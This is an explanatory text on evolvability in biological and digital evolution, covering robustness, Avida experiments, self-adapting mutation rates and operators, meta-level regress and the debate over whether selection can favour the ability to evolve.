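Modularity isn't always the best arrangement for evolvability. Pélabon and colleagues cite Thomas Hansen's argument that if many genes affect many traits, each trait has more genes through which it can vary. When these genes affect the traits in different combinations, a change in one gene can compensate for the side effects of a change in another. *Biological Evolvability* adds that when two systems share a function, changing it in both at once may be useful.

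### Robustness and neutral networks

*Robustness* is the ability to keep functioning despite mutations, so it seems to be the opposite of evolvability. A robust genotype has many neutral neighbours, which are mutants with the same fitness. These have neutral neighbours of their own, and together they form a *neutral network*, a set of equally fit genotypes through which a population can drift one mutation at a time.

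Robustness reduces the variety of phenotypes available in the short run but can increase it later. Suppose a fragile genotype has 100 neighbours, of which 10 are neutral, and a robust one has 100, of which 40 are neutral. One mutation can reach at most 90 new phenotypes from the fragile genotype and 60 from the robust one. Suppose each population can also drift one neutral step before it mutates again. If the neutral neighbours have the same proportions, and every other mutant has a different phenotype, the totals are 90 + 10 × 90 = 990 for the fragile genotype and 60 + 40 × 60 = 2,460 for the robust one. But drift adds no new phenotypes if all the neutral genotypes have the same 60 phenotypes around them.

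Robustness can also help a population directly when mutations are frequent. Suppose the fragile genotype produces 10 offspring in the time the robust one produces 8, and every non-neutral mutation is fatal. If one offspring in ten carries a mutation, the fragile genotype has 9.1 surviving offspring and the robust one about 7.5. If eight in ten carry one, the fragile genotype has 2.8 and the robust one about 4.2, so the robust genotype wins despite reproducing more slowly. Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this effect in Avida in 2001 and called it *survival of the flattest*, because the winner occupies a low but broad peak in the fitness landscape.

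In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, Elena and Sanjuán (2008) used high mutation rates to obtain robust organisms. They evolved 180 Avida populations under nine combinations of mutation rate and population size, and kept the 62 whose most common organism performed all four rewarded logic tasks. They then tested every possible single mutant of each of these organisms. The table compares the most fragile organism with the most robust one, which had similar fitness.

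| Share of single mutants | Most fragile | Most robust |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 89.1% | 56.8% |
| Neutral | 10.4% | 39.9% |
| Beneficial | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Beneficial after four more tasks earned rewards | 0.3% | 6.6% |

In the new environment with eight rewarded tasks, the robust organism had about 20 times as many beneficial mutants as the fragile one, but its descendants adapted more slowly at first. At a mutation rate of 0.3 per genome, they lagged behind the fragile organism's descendants for about 50 generations before overtaking them. At a rate of 0.03, they took about 650 generations to catch up.

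Elena and Sanjuán suggest that harmful mutations explain why a robust population at first benefits less from its beneficial mutations, although it produces more of them. Harmful mutations do less damage in a robust population, so selection removes them more slowly. Avida organisms reproduce without exchanging genes, so a beneficial mutation that arises in a genome with harmful ones is inherited along with them.

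The long-term advantage of robustness is less certain than this one comparison suggests. When the researchers evolved all 62 organisms in the eight-task environment, the correlation between robustness and the gain in fitness eventually became positive at every mutation rate, but it was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. With 62 organisms, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be unlikely to arise by chance. In an environment with 77 rewarded tasks, the correlation stayed negative at the lowest and highest mutation rates.

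Results from experiments on living organisms are also mixed. Pélabon and colleagues describe an *E. coli* experiment in which a fluorescent protein evolved faster towards a new function in populations that had accumulated hidden genetic variation. In another experiment, fruit flies showed more genetic variation in their resistance to drying out after their population had shrunk, but they responded to selection less strongly than expected from that variation. Hidden variation helps only if some of it is useful in the new conditions.

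### Why the measures disagree

Researchers have several ways of putting a number on evolvability, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of beneficial mutants | How many single mutants are fitter | The size of each improvement, and anything more than one mutation away |
| Diversity of offspring | How many different phenotypes the offspring have | Whether any of them is useful |
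| Speed of adaptation | The rise in fitness in a new environment over a fixed time | How much of the rise is due to the environment, the mutation rate or the time allowed |
| Existing heritable variation | How much the members of a population differ genetically in a trait | What future mutations could add |

Mengistu, Lehman and Clune (2016), in *Evolvability Search*, measured evolvability by the diversity of offspring because it doesn't depend on any particular goal. They generated many offspring from each simulated robot and scored the parent by how differently the offspring behaved from one another. They acknowledge that no definition of evolvability is generally accepted, and that others tie it to adaptation.

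The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two genotypes, A and B. Suppose A's 100 mutants all behave differently and one is an improvement, while five of B's 100 mutants are improvements that share the same new behaviour and the other 95 behave just as B does. B has the larger share of beneficial mutants, but A's offspring are far more diverse. The speed of adaptation also depends on the size of the improvements. A new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of avoiding early loss through chance. If A's improvement gives a 10 per cent advantage and each of B's gives 1 per cent, A produces about 0.2 lasting improvements per generation and B about 5 × 0.02 = 0.1.

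Biologists who study wild or farmed populations usually measure existing variation, using the additive genetic variance *V*ₐ. This is the part of a trait's variance that comes from the separate effects of genes and therefore predicts the response to selection. For a long time they divided it by the trait's total variance, which gives the *heritability*. Pélabon and colleagues recommend dividing by the square of the trait's average instead, because heritability is a poor way to compare the evolvability of different traits.

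Suppose a species has an average length of 100 millimetres, with an additive genetic variance of 10 and a total variance of 25. Its heritability for length is 10/25 = 0.4, and its mean-scaled evolvability is 10/100² = 0.1 per cent. If the average number of eggs is also 100, with an additive variance of 228 and a total variance of 912, heritability is only 0.25, but evolvability is 2.28 per cent. These heritabilities and evolvabilities are the medians for length and fertility in a collection of more than 2,500 estimates that Pélabon and colleagues reproduce. Under selection as strong as selection on fitness itself, a typical length would take 715 generations to double, and fertility would take 30. Fertility has more additive variance relative to its average, but its heritability is lower because additive variance makes up a smaller share of its total variance.

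### Programs that copy themselves but hardly evolve

Most Avida experiments start with an ancestor program written by people, so its ability to evolve might be a result of good design. To find ancestors that nobody had designed, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated three billion random programs, a billion each of 8, 15 and 30 instructions. They found 170 that could copy themselves and whose offspring could do so too. Many of these miscopied their genomes even without outside errors, because their own code made the same mistakes each time.

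LaBar and colleagues let ten populations evolve from each replicator for 1,000 generations, rewarding only faster reproduction. Most replicators more than doubled their fitness. About 3 per cent did not, and the researchers call these evolutionarily sterile. The label is a little strong, since a replicator can improve without doubling its fitness, and one that starts out fast has less room to improve. Still, a program's ability to copy itself didn't guarantee that it could adapt much.

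Next they rewarded nine logic functions and ran ten populations from each of the 58 replicators that were 15 instructions long, for 10,000 generations. Every replicator evolved at least one function in at least one population. The standard hand-written ancestor of the same length did worst, evolving functions in only one of its ten populations.

LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, then found that some replicators can be better at evolving speed and others at evolving new functions. Among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, they found 75 replicators. All but one fell into two classes, which the researchers named *hc* and *fg* after short instruction sequences in their genomes.

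| | *hc* replicators | *fg* replicators |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 62 | 12 |
| Evolved a function in all ten populations | 1 | 7 |
| Never evolved a function | 36 | 2 |

However, the highest reproduction speeds all evolved from *hc* replicators, because these take fewer steps to start copying. Before copying, a program must separate its read and write positions by 15 instructions. An *hc* replicator does this with a jump, while an *fg* replicator runs through its copying loop about 15 times. With a loop of *L* instructions, *V* of which copy, the fittest *hc* replicators need 15 − *L* + 15*L*/*V* steps to reproduce, and *fg* replicators need 15*L* more.

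For a loop of three instructions with one copy instruction, the total is 57 steps for *hc* and 102 for *fg*. Adding a second copy instruction cuts the *hc* total to about 41 but the *fg* total only to about 101. The change therefore gives *hc* replicators a large advantage and *fg* replicators almost none. It is also harder for *fg* replicators to make, because expanding their loop takes at least two mutations.

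Mutations that speed up copying use up parts of the short genome that could otherwise have changed into code for a new function. To test this explanation, LaBar and colleagues first let the replicators evolve for speed alone, then rewarded functions. The number of *hc* replicators that evolved any function fell from 26 to 7, while the *fg* replicators did about as well as before. The *fg* replicators had fewer ways to become faster, so they had kept more neutral positions, where mutations could accumulate until they produced a function.

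A similar conflict may have affected early life. LaBar and colleagues cite an experiment on the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in which selection for fast copying shrank the genome and removed the genes needed to function as a virus.

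## Letting mutation rates and operators evolve

In nearly all the experiments so far, people chose the mutation rate, the operators that produce offspring, the encoding and the selection rule, and only the solutions evolved. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to let these parts of the algorithm evolve too, by putting them into the genotype. They started with numerical settings, then moved on to the operators, the encoding and the selection rule.

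### Step sizes that evolve

The step size, σ, is the typical size of the random amount that an evolution strategy adds to each number in its genotype. Small steps make slow progress and large ones overshoot, and the best size shrinks as the search nears the optimum, so no fixed value suits a whole run. According to Beyer and Schwefel's *Evolution strategies* (2002), Ingo Rechenberg analysed two simple landscapes in his 1971 dissertation and found that, at the best step size, about one mutation in five was an improvement. He also showed in simulations that a population can adjust its step size without outside control.

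*Self-adaptation*, which Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in the 1970s, stores σ in the genotype next to the solution *x*. The program mutates σ first and then uses the new value to mutate *x*:

σ′ = σ × exp(τ × *N*(0,1))

*x*′ = *x* + σ′ × *N*(0,1)

Here *N*(0,1) is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant τ determines how fast the step size can change and is usually 1/√(2*n*) for *n* variables. The exponential keeps σ positive and makes doubling as likely as halving.

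Suppose the goal is to bring a number *x* as close to 0 as possible, starting from *x* = 10 with σ = 1 and τ = 0.7. In each generation the program makes three offspring, keeps the best and discards the parent.

| Offspring | Parent | Draw for σ | New σ | Draw for *x* | New *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | 1.0 | 2.01 | −1.0 | 7.99 |
| B | start | −1.0 | 0.50 | −1.0 | 9.50 |
| C | start | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 10.50 |
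| D | A | 0.5 | 2.86 | −1.2 | 4.56 |
| E | A | −1.0 | 1.00 | −1.2 | 6.79 |
| F | A | 1.0 | 4.06 | 0.8 | 11.23 |

A and B had the same draw for *x*, and A got further only because its step size was larger. A wins, so D, E and F all start from a step size of 2.01. D then wins for the same reason, and the next generation starts from 2.86. The program never scored the step size, which spread because it was in the same genotype as the solution it had produced. Hitchhiking, which did so much damage on R1, is useful here. Biologists call this *second-order selection*, the selection of a trait through the success of the variants it helps to produce.

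Near the goal, the same process favours small steps. From *x* = 1, a draw of −1.2 leads to −2.43 with a step size of 2.86, but to 0.04 with a step size of 0.8.

Beyer and Schwefel warn that the program must mutate σ before *x*. If it mutated *x* with the parent's σ and attached a new σ afterwards, A's position would be no evidence that 2.01 was a good step size. Frans and Witkowski (2021) show the effect of this reversed order in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*. Their genotypes contain a number *X*, which is also the fitness, and a number *R*, which sets how far *X* can move. The change in *X* depends on the parent's *R*. When only the best genotype survived each generation, *R* showed no trend, because all the competing offspring had used the same *R*. When many genotypes survived, *R* rose steadily, because lines with a larger *R* had time to reach a higher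 *X* than the others.

Selection must also be strong enough to keep steps from becoming too small. Schwefel noticed that Rechenberg's first strategy with several parents tended to shrink its steps whether or not this was appropriate. Tiny steps succeed more often than large ones, although each success gains less. If one mutation in five succeeds at the best step size, the program needs at least five offspring for each parent it keeps, or selection favors smaller steps. Some programmers simply set a minimum step size. Lecture slides from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, include a rule that raises any smaller step size to the minimum.

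The formula for mutating the step size, σ, can cause problems because it is biased upward. Omeradzic and Beyer point out in *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies* that although doubling and halving are equally likely, mutation on average multiplies σ by exp(τ²/2). With 20 variables this is an increase of only 1.3 per cent per generation, but without selection it would multiply the average step size by about 3.5 in 100 generations. They tested the formula on the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in regular dents, with 2,000 offspring per generation. All 100 runs stalled before reaching the bottom. When they replaced the exponential with σ × (1 + τ × *N*(0,1)), which has no upward bias, all 100 runs reached it. On a bowl with more closely spaced dents, the unbiased formula also failed, because the steps shrank until the search got stuck in a dent.

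### Why selection settles on low mutation rates

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, similarly let mutation rates evolve in Avida organisms. They first searched for the best fixed rate by running populations of 3,600 organisms at 15 rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, with 50 runs at each rate. After about 15,000 generations, fitness was highest at 4.6 mutations per genome. They then let each organism inherit its parent's mutation rate, with a 50 per cent chance of a small change.

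| Mutation rate | Final fitness relative to the ancestor (mean of log₁₀) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 per genome | 14.45 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

Populations that started with a mutation rate of 0.001 stayed at less than a hundredth of the best rate. In those that started at 10, the rate fell past the best rate and kept falling.

This happens because harmful mutations reduce an organism's offspring immediately, while helpful ones may take hundreds of generations to appear. If 60 per cent of mutations are harmful, only about 6 per cent of offspring avoid them at 4.6 mutations per genome, compared with 55 per cent at one mutation per genome and all of them at zero. Clune and colleagues put organisms with the best long-term rate in competition with otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The non-mutating organisms drove the others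 extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 runs, although they could never improve. Organisms with one mutation per genome also won all 50 of their contests, in fewer than 800 generations.

Yet self-adaptation often works well in evolution strategies. Clune and colleagues suspected that its success depended on the shape of the fitness landscape. They tested this with genomes of ten positions, where fitness depended only on how many of those positions contained a key instruction. Every 300 generations the environment switched between rewarding and penalizing that instruction, so the population always had something to adapt to. When the landscape had no valley or a narrow one, the mutation rate evolved close to the best value. As they widened the valley, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell, eventually by orders of magnitude.

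Another competition showed that the length of the wait matters. On a landscape with a valley three steps wide, organisms with the best mutation rate, 0.24 mutations per genome, competed with others whose rate was 0.06.

| Starting position | 0.24 took over | 0.06 took over | Undecided after 300 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the lower peak | 149 | 24 | 77 |
| One organism with rate 0.24 already across the valley | 242 | 0 | 8 |

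The low mutation rate took over fairly rarely even when there was a wait, but each change of season brought another wait and another chance. Once a low rate takes over, the next crossing takes longer, which gives an even lower rate time to spread.

On a smooth fitness slope, a good step size benefits the first offspring that uses it. In a wide fitness valley, a high mutation rate helps only after many generations of losses, and by then the genotypes that had it may be extinct. Clune and colleagues think this explains why programmers succeeded with self-adapting mutation rates on simple test problems but not on complicated ones. They expect a high fixed rate to do better on many complicated problems.

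The result held across different ancestors, numbers of rewarded functions and ways of mutating the rate. It also arose even though Avida organisms reproduce asexually, which should have helped high mutation rates evolve, because a gene for a high rate stays with the useful mutations it causes. Sexual reproduction would separate them. However, the best rate of 4.6 applies to populations judged after 15,000 generations, and a shorter experiment would favour a different rate. The environment also matters. In *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model*, selection favoured larger genetic changes in simulated proteins when their landscape shifted faster or further.

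One way to avoid this short-sightedness is to score whole runs. In the 1980s John Grefenstette used one genetic algorithm to tune another. Each genotype in the outer algorithm was a list of settings for the inner one, such as population size, crossover rate and mutation rate, and its score was how well the inner algorithm performed with those settings. An outer algorithm of this kind can find high mutation rates whose benefits appear late in a run, as Clune and colleagues did by hand with their 15 fixed rates. But testing 1,000 lists of settings with inner runs of 5,000 evaluations each takes five million evaluations, and somebody still has to choose the outer algorithm's settings.

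### Operators that evolve

A mutation rate determines how many changes an offspring has, but not which changes occur together. In the example of the robot in a room, changing "forward" (10) into "left" (01) takes two flips. If each bit flips independently with probability 0.001, the change happens once in a million copies. An operator that flipped both bits together with probability 0.001 would produce the change 1,000 times as often.

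In *Adaptation and Ruggedness in an Evolvability Landscape* (2003), Van Belle and Ackley let patterns of mutation evolve. Each individual had ordinary genes, which determined its fitness, and separate "evolvability genes", which determined how its offspring were likely to differ from it. The environment changed in a partly predictable way, so some patterns of mutation were more useful than others. Populations with evolving patterns did significantly better than populations whose genes mutated independently, but worse than populations given the right pattern from the start.

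Van Belle and Ackley also tried two fixed patterns that were close to the right one, and both performed extremely badly. They describe this as a cliff in the "evolvability landscape", which assigns to each pattern of mutation the performance of a population that uses it. The cliff makes it harder to evolve a good operator, since a pattern that is almost right may give almost no benefit. The evolvability landscape can therefore be rugged, like the fitness landscapes on which Clune's organisms failed to evolve optimal mutation rates.

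Genetic programming allows more radical changes, because the genotype is a program and an operator can be one too. Dioşan and Oltean describe two examples in *Evolutionary Design of Evolutionary Algorithms*. Bruce Edmonds evolved two populations, one of candidate solutions and one of operators that act on them. Lee Spector and Alan Robinson designed a language called Push, in which a single program contains both code for solving the problem and code for building its own children. They called this *autoconstructive evolution* and used Push to find formulas that fit data.

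In Avida, most mutations come from the copying instruction's built-in error rate, but in autoconstructive evolution the parent's code determines how a child will differ from it. This lets much more of the mutation process evolve, but also makes it easy to evolve a parent that copies itself almost perfectly. Clune's competitions suggest that such a parent would often win in the short term.

### Encodings that evolve

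An early experiment with evolution strategies let the length of the genotype change. In the late 1960s, Schwefel and colleagues were designing a nozzle for a jet of hot water and steam. They described the nozzle by its diameters at regular distances and imitated gene duplication and deletion by adding and removing diameters, so the nozzle could grow or shrink and its narrowest point could move. The resulting nozzle worked unexpectedly well, and its shape was so strange that engineers took a while to understand the flow inside it.

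In that experiment each number still stood for a diameter. In *Evolvability of the Genotype-Phenotype Relation in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms*, Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv let the meaning of the genome evolve as well. Their organisms resemble Avida's, but each genome begins with a description of the processor that will run it. The sequence RRSSSBSS, for example, specifies two registers that hold one number each, and two stacks, one holding three numbers and the other two. The genome then defines its own instructions from simpler built-in ones, and ends with the program that copies the organism. In one of the two hand-written ancestors, these three parts took up 8, 52 and 18 positions.

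When only fast reproduction mattered, evolution cut the time to first offspring from this ancestor's 857 processor cycles to about 500. When the organisms could also earn extra processor time by performing calculations, their instructions changed radically, which was necessary because the ancestor had no instructions for reading and writing numbers. The parts of the genome also became interwoven, and some code acquired two or more meanings depending on where the processor encountered it.

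The processors hardly changed. Organisms with more or fewer registers appeared, but the original design never fell below 90 per cent of the population. The number of instructions stayed the same. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv suggest this may be because of how the genome refers to instructions. A reference is a number that wraps around when it exceeds the number of instructions, so 13 means instruction 3 in a set of ten but instruction 4 in a set of nine. Deleting one instruction can therefore change what many references mean.

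The researchers found no sign that evolvable processors gave the organisms more or less evolutionary potential than fixed ones. Each setup had five runs of a few thousand generations, and the researchers expect larger changes to need more time or a more flexible way of referring to instructions. So far, the experiment shows that organisms can survive with their encoding under genetic control, but not that they benefit from it.

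### Selection rules that evolve

Dioşan and Oltean use evolution to assemble a whole evolutionary algorithm. In one version they describe from earlier work, a genotype is a list of instructions such as "mutate individual 5 and put the result in place 0" or "put the better of individuals 3 and 6 in place 7". The program starts with a random population and repeats the list for a set number of generations, and the best solution found determines the list's score. Evolution can therefore change which individuals compete, when they compete and what happens to the winner.

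Their newer version also evolves whether each new individual joins the population or replaces an existing member. The evolved algorithms performed about as well as standard ones on several well-known test problems, and sometimes better. With the earlier methods, evolving a competitive algorithm could take several hours to several days. The outer algorithm kept its population size, mutation rate and crossover rate fixed.

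Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, used a neural network to perform selection. A typical evolution strategy samples candidates around a central point and moves that point towards a weighted average of the candidates. A common hand-written rule gives equal weight to the best half and none to the rest. Lange and colleagues' network instead calculates the weights from each candidate's score, its rank, and whether it beats the best so far. A second part of the network adjusts how fast the central point and the step sizes change. The whole network has fewer than 500 parameters.

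An outer loop evolved those parameters with CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that adapts the size and shape of its mutations by a hand-written formula. In each of 1,500 outer generations, it tested 256 networks on 128 problems, and each test used 16 candidates for 50 generations. This required about 39 billion evaluations, which was feasible because the problems were simple mathematical functions of two to ten variables. The finished network also worked on much larger problems, including evolving other neural networks with thousands of weights. When evaluations were scarce, it beat the hand-written strategies on five of seven robot-control tasks.

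To work out what it had learned, the researchers held the speed of movement constant. This made little difference, so most of the benefit came from the weights, which a short formula approximates well. Under that formula, the best candidate gets about twice the weight of one a quarter of the way down the ranking and about 21,000 times the weight of one in the middle. The evolved rule is thus a softer version of the familiar rule of averaging the better candidates and ignoring the others.

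A recent successor is a learned strategy that starts out as a simplified version of CMA-ES, a hand-written algorithm. It is described in a paper produced by coding agents and included in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026). Before training, the strategy's networks leave the algorithm's calculations unchanged, and training can only scale parts of those calculations up or down within set limits. If the trained strategy does well, some of the credit may therefore belong to the original algorithm. The paper examines how much, a question that applies to the whole field because, according to the paper, researchers almost never learn such rules from scratch.

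### The regress of levels

In these experiments, a fixed rule controlled how each evolving part changed. The constant τ controlled changes in the step size, and CMA-ES controlled changes in Lange's network. A programmer can let τ evolve too, but then needs a rule for mutating τ.

*Promptbreeder* (2023) makes the levels easy to see because they are all written in English. A language model rewrites a task prompt by following a second prompt, the mutation-prompt. To improve the mutation-prompt, the model follows a third prompt, which in one version is a fixed sentence that the system never changes: "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:".

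Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, studied the levels mathematically. In their model, each genotype is a list of numbers. The first number is the fitness, and in every generation each number grows by the value of the next one plus random noise. Without the noise, a list that starts as 0, 0, 1 has a fitness of 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 in successive generations. They proved that selection on fitness alone also favours larger values at the higher levels, provided that more than one genotype survives each generation. The last number has none after it, so it changes only by noise, whose size the experimenter sets.

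When the task was to track a changing quantity, whether adding a level helped depended on how the quantity changed. For *t*², the average error fell from 13 million with no extra levels to 7.5 with one, 0.77 with two and 0.56 with three. For a sine wave, adding the third level increased the error about thirteenfold.

The value of the topmost setting often matters less than expected. Clune and colleagues varied the probability of a change in the mutation rate across four orders of magnitude. On the simple landscape with a three-step valley, the mutation rate always reached the same value, though at different speeds. Omeradzic and Beyer found that the stall on the Rastrigin function doesn't depend on τ, though it does depend on the formula that contains τ. A designer who stops adding levels of control after one or two may lose little, as long as the last rule has no harmful bias.

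A more ambitious way to end the regress is to let a program change itself, including the procedure it uses to make changes. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the last number grows by its own value each generation, so it doubles, apart from noise, and fitness grows exponentially. They concede that this exact form is probably unsuitable for most real tasks.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, built a neural network that rewrites all its own weights as it runs, with no outside rule proposing changes. The system stores the versions that the network produces and runs the better ones more often. On a pole-balancing task, these self-made changes led to faster progress than random changes of a carefully tuned size, which suggests that selection had also favoured networks that were better at changing themselves. The two methods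 did not differ on an easier task, choosing between two levers of which only one gave a reward. Each test had only five runs, and the network learned to balance the pole for only about 100 steps.

Lange and colleagues tried a similar loop in which a randomly initialized network guided the evolution of its own parameters. The network improved, and it also worked on robot-control tasks it hadn't trained on. A previously trained network in the same role made faster progress, but the strategies it produced did not carry over to those tasks.

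Both experiments end the regress for variation by removing the separate optimizer that proposes changes, but they still depend on selection. In Lange's loop, people chose the scoring problems and the rule that a new guiding network replaces the old one only when it scores higher. Kirsch and Schmidhuber chose the rule that gives better versions more running time, and they leave open whether it counts as a minimal optimizer. It seems to be one, since without it the network's changes wouldn't tend to improve anything.

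Putting the score under the program's control wouldn't help, because a program could then succeed by giving itself the highest score, whatever it did. Digital organisms avoid this problem when nobody rewards tasks, because they can't escape the competition for space and processor time by rewriting their genomes. Living things are in the same position, since no gene determines that a finite world has room for only some of their offspring. The regress therefore has to end in something that doesn't evolve, though not necessarily a designed optimizer. In programs meant to solve a problem, including language-model systems such as Hyperagents, the fixed part is usually a score people chose, and a better way of searching will spread only if it raises that score.

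## Whether selection can favour the ability to evolve

Evolution strategies evolve useful step sizes, but in Clune's experiments selection drove Avida's mutation rates far below the level at which populations adapted best. Both results bear on whether natural selection can make organisms better at evolving, which biologists have debated for decades. Draghi and Wagner (2008) described the hypothesis that selection directly favours evolvability as controversial. The main objection is that selection cannot favour a trait for benefits that it will bring only in the future.

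### The foresight objection

The objection has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Selection favours a genetic variant only if its bearers leave more offspring than others under present conditions.
2. A variant that merely makes useful mutations more likely later on doesn't give its bearers more offspring now.
3. Therefore selection cannot favour such a variant.

Premise 1 is right that a future benefit can't help a variant spread today, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the variant can spread once the benefit arrives. If a useful mutation occurs in an organism that carries the variant, its descendants inherit both, and the variant spreads with the mutation as they multiply. This is second-order selection. It needs no foresight, but the variant must last until a useful mutation occurs and stay with that mutation afterwards. The disagreement is over how often both conditions hold.

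Andreas Wagner (not the Wagner who worked with Draghi) explains why the conditions for second-order selection are demanding in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection* (2022). Evolvability is a propensity that shows only when mutations occur, and many organisms have fewer than one mutation per genome each time they reproduce. His main example is the *mutator*, a variant that damages DNA repair and so raises the mutation rate throughout the genome.

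Suppose mutators mutate 100 times as fast as other cells and make up one cell in 10,000. They produce about 1 per cent of all new mutations, including the helpful ones. The next helpful mutation to take over the population therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of having arisen in a mutator, in which case the mutators take over too. That chance is 100 times the mutators' share of the population, but they still usually lose. If they already make up one cell in 100, they produce about half of all new mutations and their chance is about even. This calculation leaves out harmful mutations, which mutators also produce 100 times as often.

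Mutators do best in a new environment, where helpful mutations are still available. Biologists have often seen them spread in *E. coli* populations under these conditions. Once the population has adapted, nearly all further mutations are neutral or harmful, and selection begins to remove the mutators.

Selection for robustness faces a similar difficulty, because a gene that softens the effects of mutations helps only descendants that carry mutations. According to Wagner, selection can spread such a gene only if the population size multiplied by the rate of neutral mutations per genome exceeds one. For a million microbes with one neutral mutation per 1,000 offspring, the product is 1,000. Some viruses and microbes meet the condition easily, but many organisms with more complex cells, such as animals and plants, don't.

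### Recombination and the burden of proof

Sexual reproduction tends to separate a variant from the mutations it helped to produce. Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy argued in 2006 that selection on individuals can favour evolvability only where recombination is rare or absent. Draghi and Wagner, in *The evolutionary dynamics of evolvability in a gene network model*, trace this argument to models of mutators.

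Suppose a rare mutator gene produces a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage in a population of 10,000, and the two lie on different chromosomes. The mutation takes nearly 100 generations to reach half the population. Each mating separates it from the mutator with a probability of one half, so after ten generations only about one in 1,000 of the mutation's carriers still has the mutator through inheritance from the original mutant. By then the mutation has spread to only two or three individuals on average, so its later spread does almost nothing to make the mutator more common.

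Sniegowski (2017) pointed out in a lecture that the same problem arises for sex and recombination. Both might be adaptations for evolvability, but they also have disadvantages, so biologists still have to explain how a gene that promotes them spreads within a population.

Draghi and Wagner report a broader objection from Michael Lynch, who holds that only selection between groups could increase evolvability. Selection between groups is usually weak, because individuals are born and die much more often than groups form and die out. Lynch also criticizes the habit of interpreting almost every feature of living things as an adaptation in *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007). He thinks genome sequencing and population genetics have made this view untenable.

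Lynch's criticism puts a burden of proof on anyone who says that evolvability is an adaptation. Modular genomes, for example, may make evolution easier, but that doesn't show that selection favoured modularity for this reason. The increase in evolvability could have been a by-product.

### Evolvability as a by-product

In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) propose that evolvability can rise without any pressure to adapt. Their simplest model has 40,000 organisms, none with any advantage over another, on a grid of *niches*, or ways of life. Each organism has only two heritable properties, its niche and its evolvability, which is the probability that it moves to a neighbouring niche in a given generation. All start in the same niche with an evolvability of 0.05. Occasionally an organism's evolvability changes by a small random amount, up or down.

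After 3,000 generations, average evolvability in the population was unchanged. But when Lehman and Stanley averaged within each niche first and then across niches, it had risen. The more evolvable organisms had spread further, over many niches, while the less evolvable ones remained crowded near the start. For example, if four organisms have an evolvability of 0.02 and four have 0.08, the population average is 0.05. If the first four share one niche and the others have a niche each, the average per niche is (0.02 + 4 × 0.08)/5 = 0.068. A biologist who sampled one organism from every niche would think that evolvability had increased, and might attribute the increase to selection.

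In a second model, average evolvability did rise across the whole population. The population starts from one individual, every organism has two offspring, and each niche holds at most five organisms. When a niche is full, further arrivals die, whatever their properties. Evolvability rose because organisms that moved into empty niches could multiply there.

Lehman and Stanley describe this as a founder effect and not as pressure to outcompete others. That is correct in the sense that no organism is better suited to its niche than another, but it is still selection by Price's definition, because evolvability covaries with the number of surviving offspring. Suppose an offspring that stays in a crowded niche has about a 50 per cent chance of finding a place, while one that moves to an empty niche is certain of one. With two offspring each, an organism with an evolvability of 0.05 has on average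 2 × (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05) = 1.05 survivors, and one with 0.10 has 1.10. Premise 2 of the foresight objection fails here because the benefit of moving is immediate. When all the niches are full, offspring that move have no better chance than those that stay, and Lehman and Stanley say they would expect no increase in evolvability if the model started in that state.

They repeated both tests with simulated robots in a maze. A robot's niche was the square of a 20 × 20 grid in which it stopped, and its evolvability was the number of different squares its mutants could reach. The genotype did not encode this number directly, but the values of parents and offspring were correlated (0.77). Under random drift, evolvability again rose only when averaged over niches, while with limited niches it rose throughout the population. In a third test, with networks that could grow, evolvability rose further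 when niches depended on behaviour than when they were assigned at random.

These models treat evolvability as the ability to produce different offspring, useful or not, and assume that some niches are still unfilled. They show that a long-term rise in this kind of evolvability wouldn't be evidence of adaptation to changing environments, but they don't show which process caused such a rise in any real group of organisms.

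Evolvability can also be a by-product of ordinary selection for present performance. Wagner describes a 2020 experiment in which he and his colleagues evolved a yellow fluorescent protein in *E. coli*. For four rounds of mutation and selection, they kept only the brightest 20 per cent of yellow cells in some populations, every cell that glowed yellow in others, and cells of any kind in a third group. They then selected all 12 populations equally strongly for green light for another four rounds. The populations most strongly selected for yellow became green fastest and reached the highest intensity.

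Several mutations that had spread under strong selection helped the protein fold properly. This made the protein brighter immediately and also more robust, so later mutations towards green did less damage. The foresight objection does not apply to such mutations, because they are beneficial from the start.

Wagner thinks mutations that improve both fitness and evolvability may be common. Duplicating a gene, for instance, can increase the amount of an enzyme that has a weak but useful side reaction. The organism benefits now, and the spare copy can later mutate towards a new function while the original keeps its old one. But he concedes that selection on evolvability can't be the only cause of such a mutation's success. He doesn't regard the gain in evolvability as merely a side effect of brightness, though, because in the protein experiment robustness accounted for more than 75 per cent of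 each mutation's benefit to adaptation.

### Changing goals

If the environment keeps changing, useful mutations keep becoming available, so second-order selection has repeated opportunities to act. *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* (Turney, 1999) models this with a genetic algorithm in which each genotype has 50 pairs of bits. The second bit of each pair counts towards fitness. The first has no direct effect on fitness, but the second can mutate only if the first is 1.

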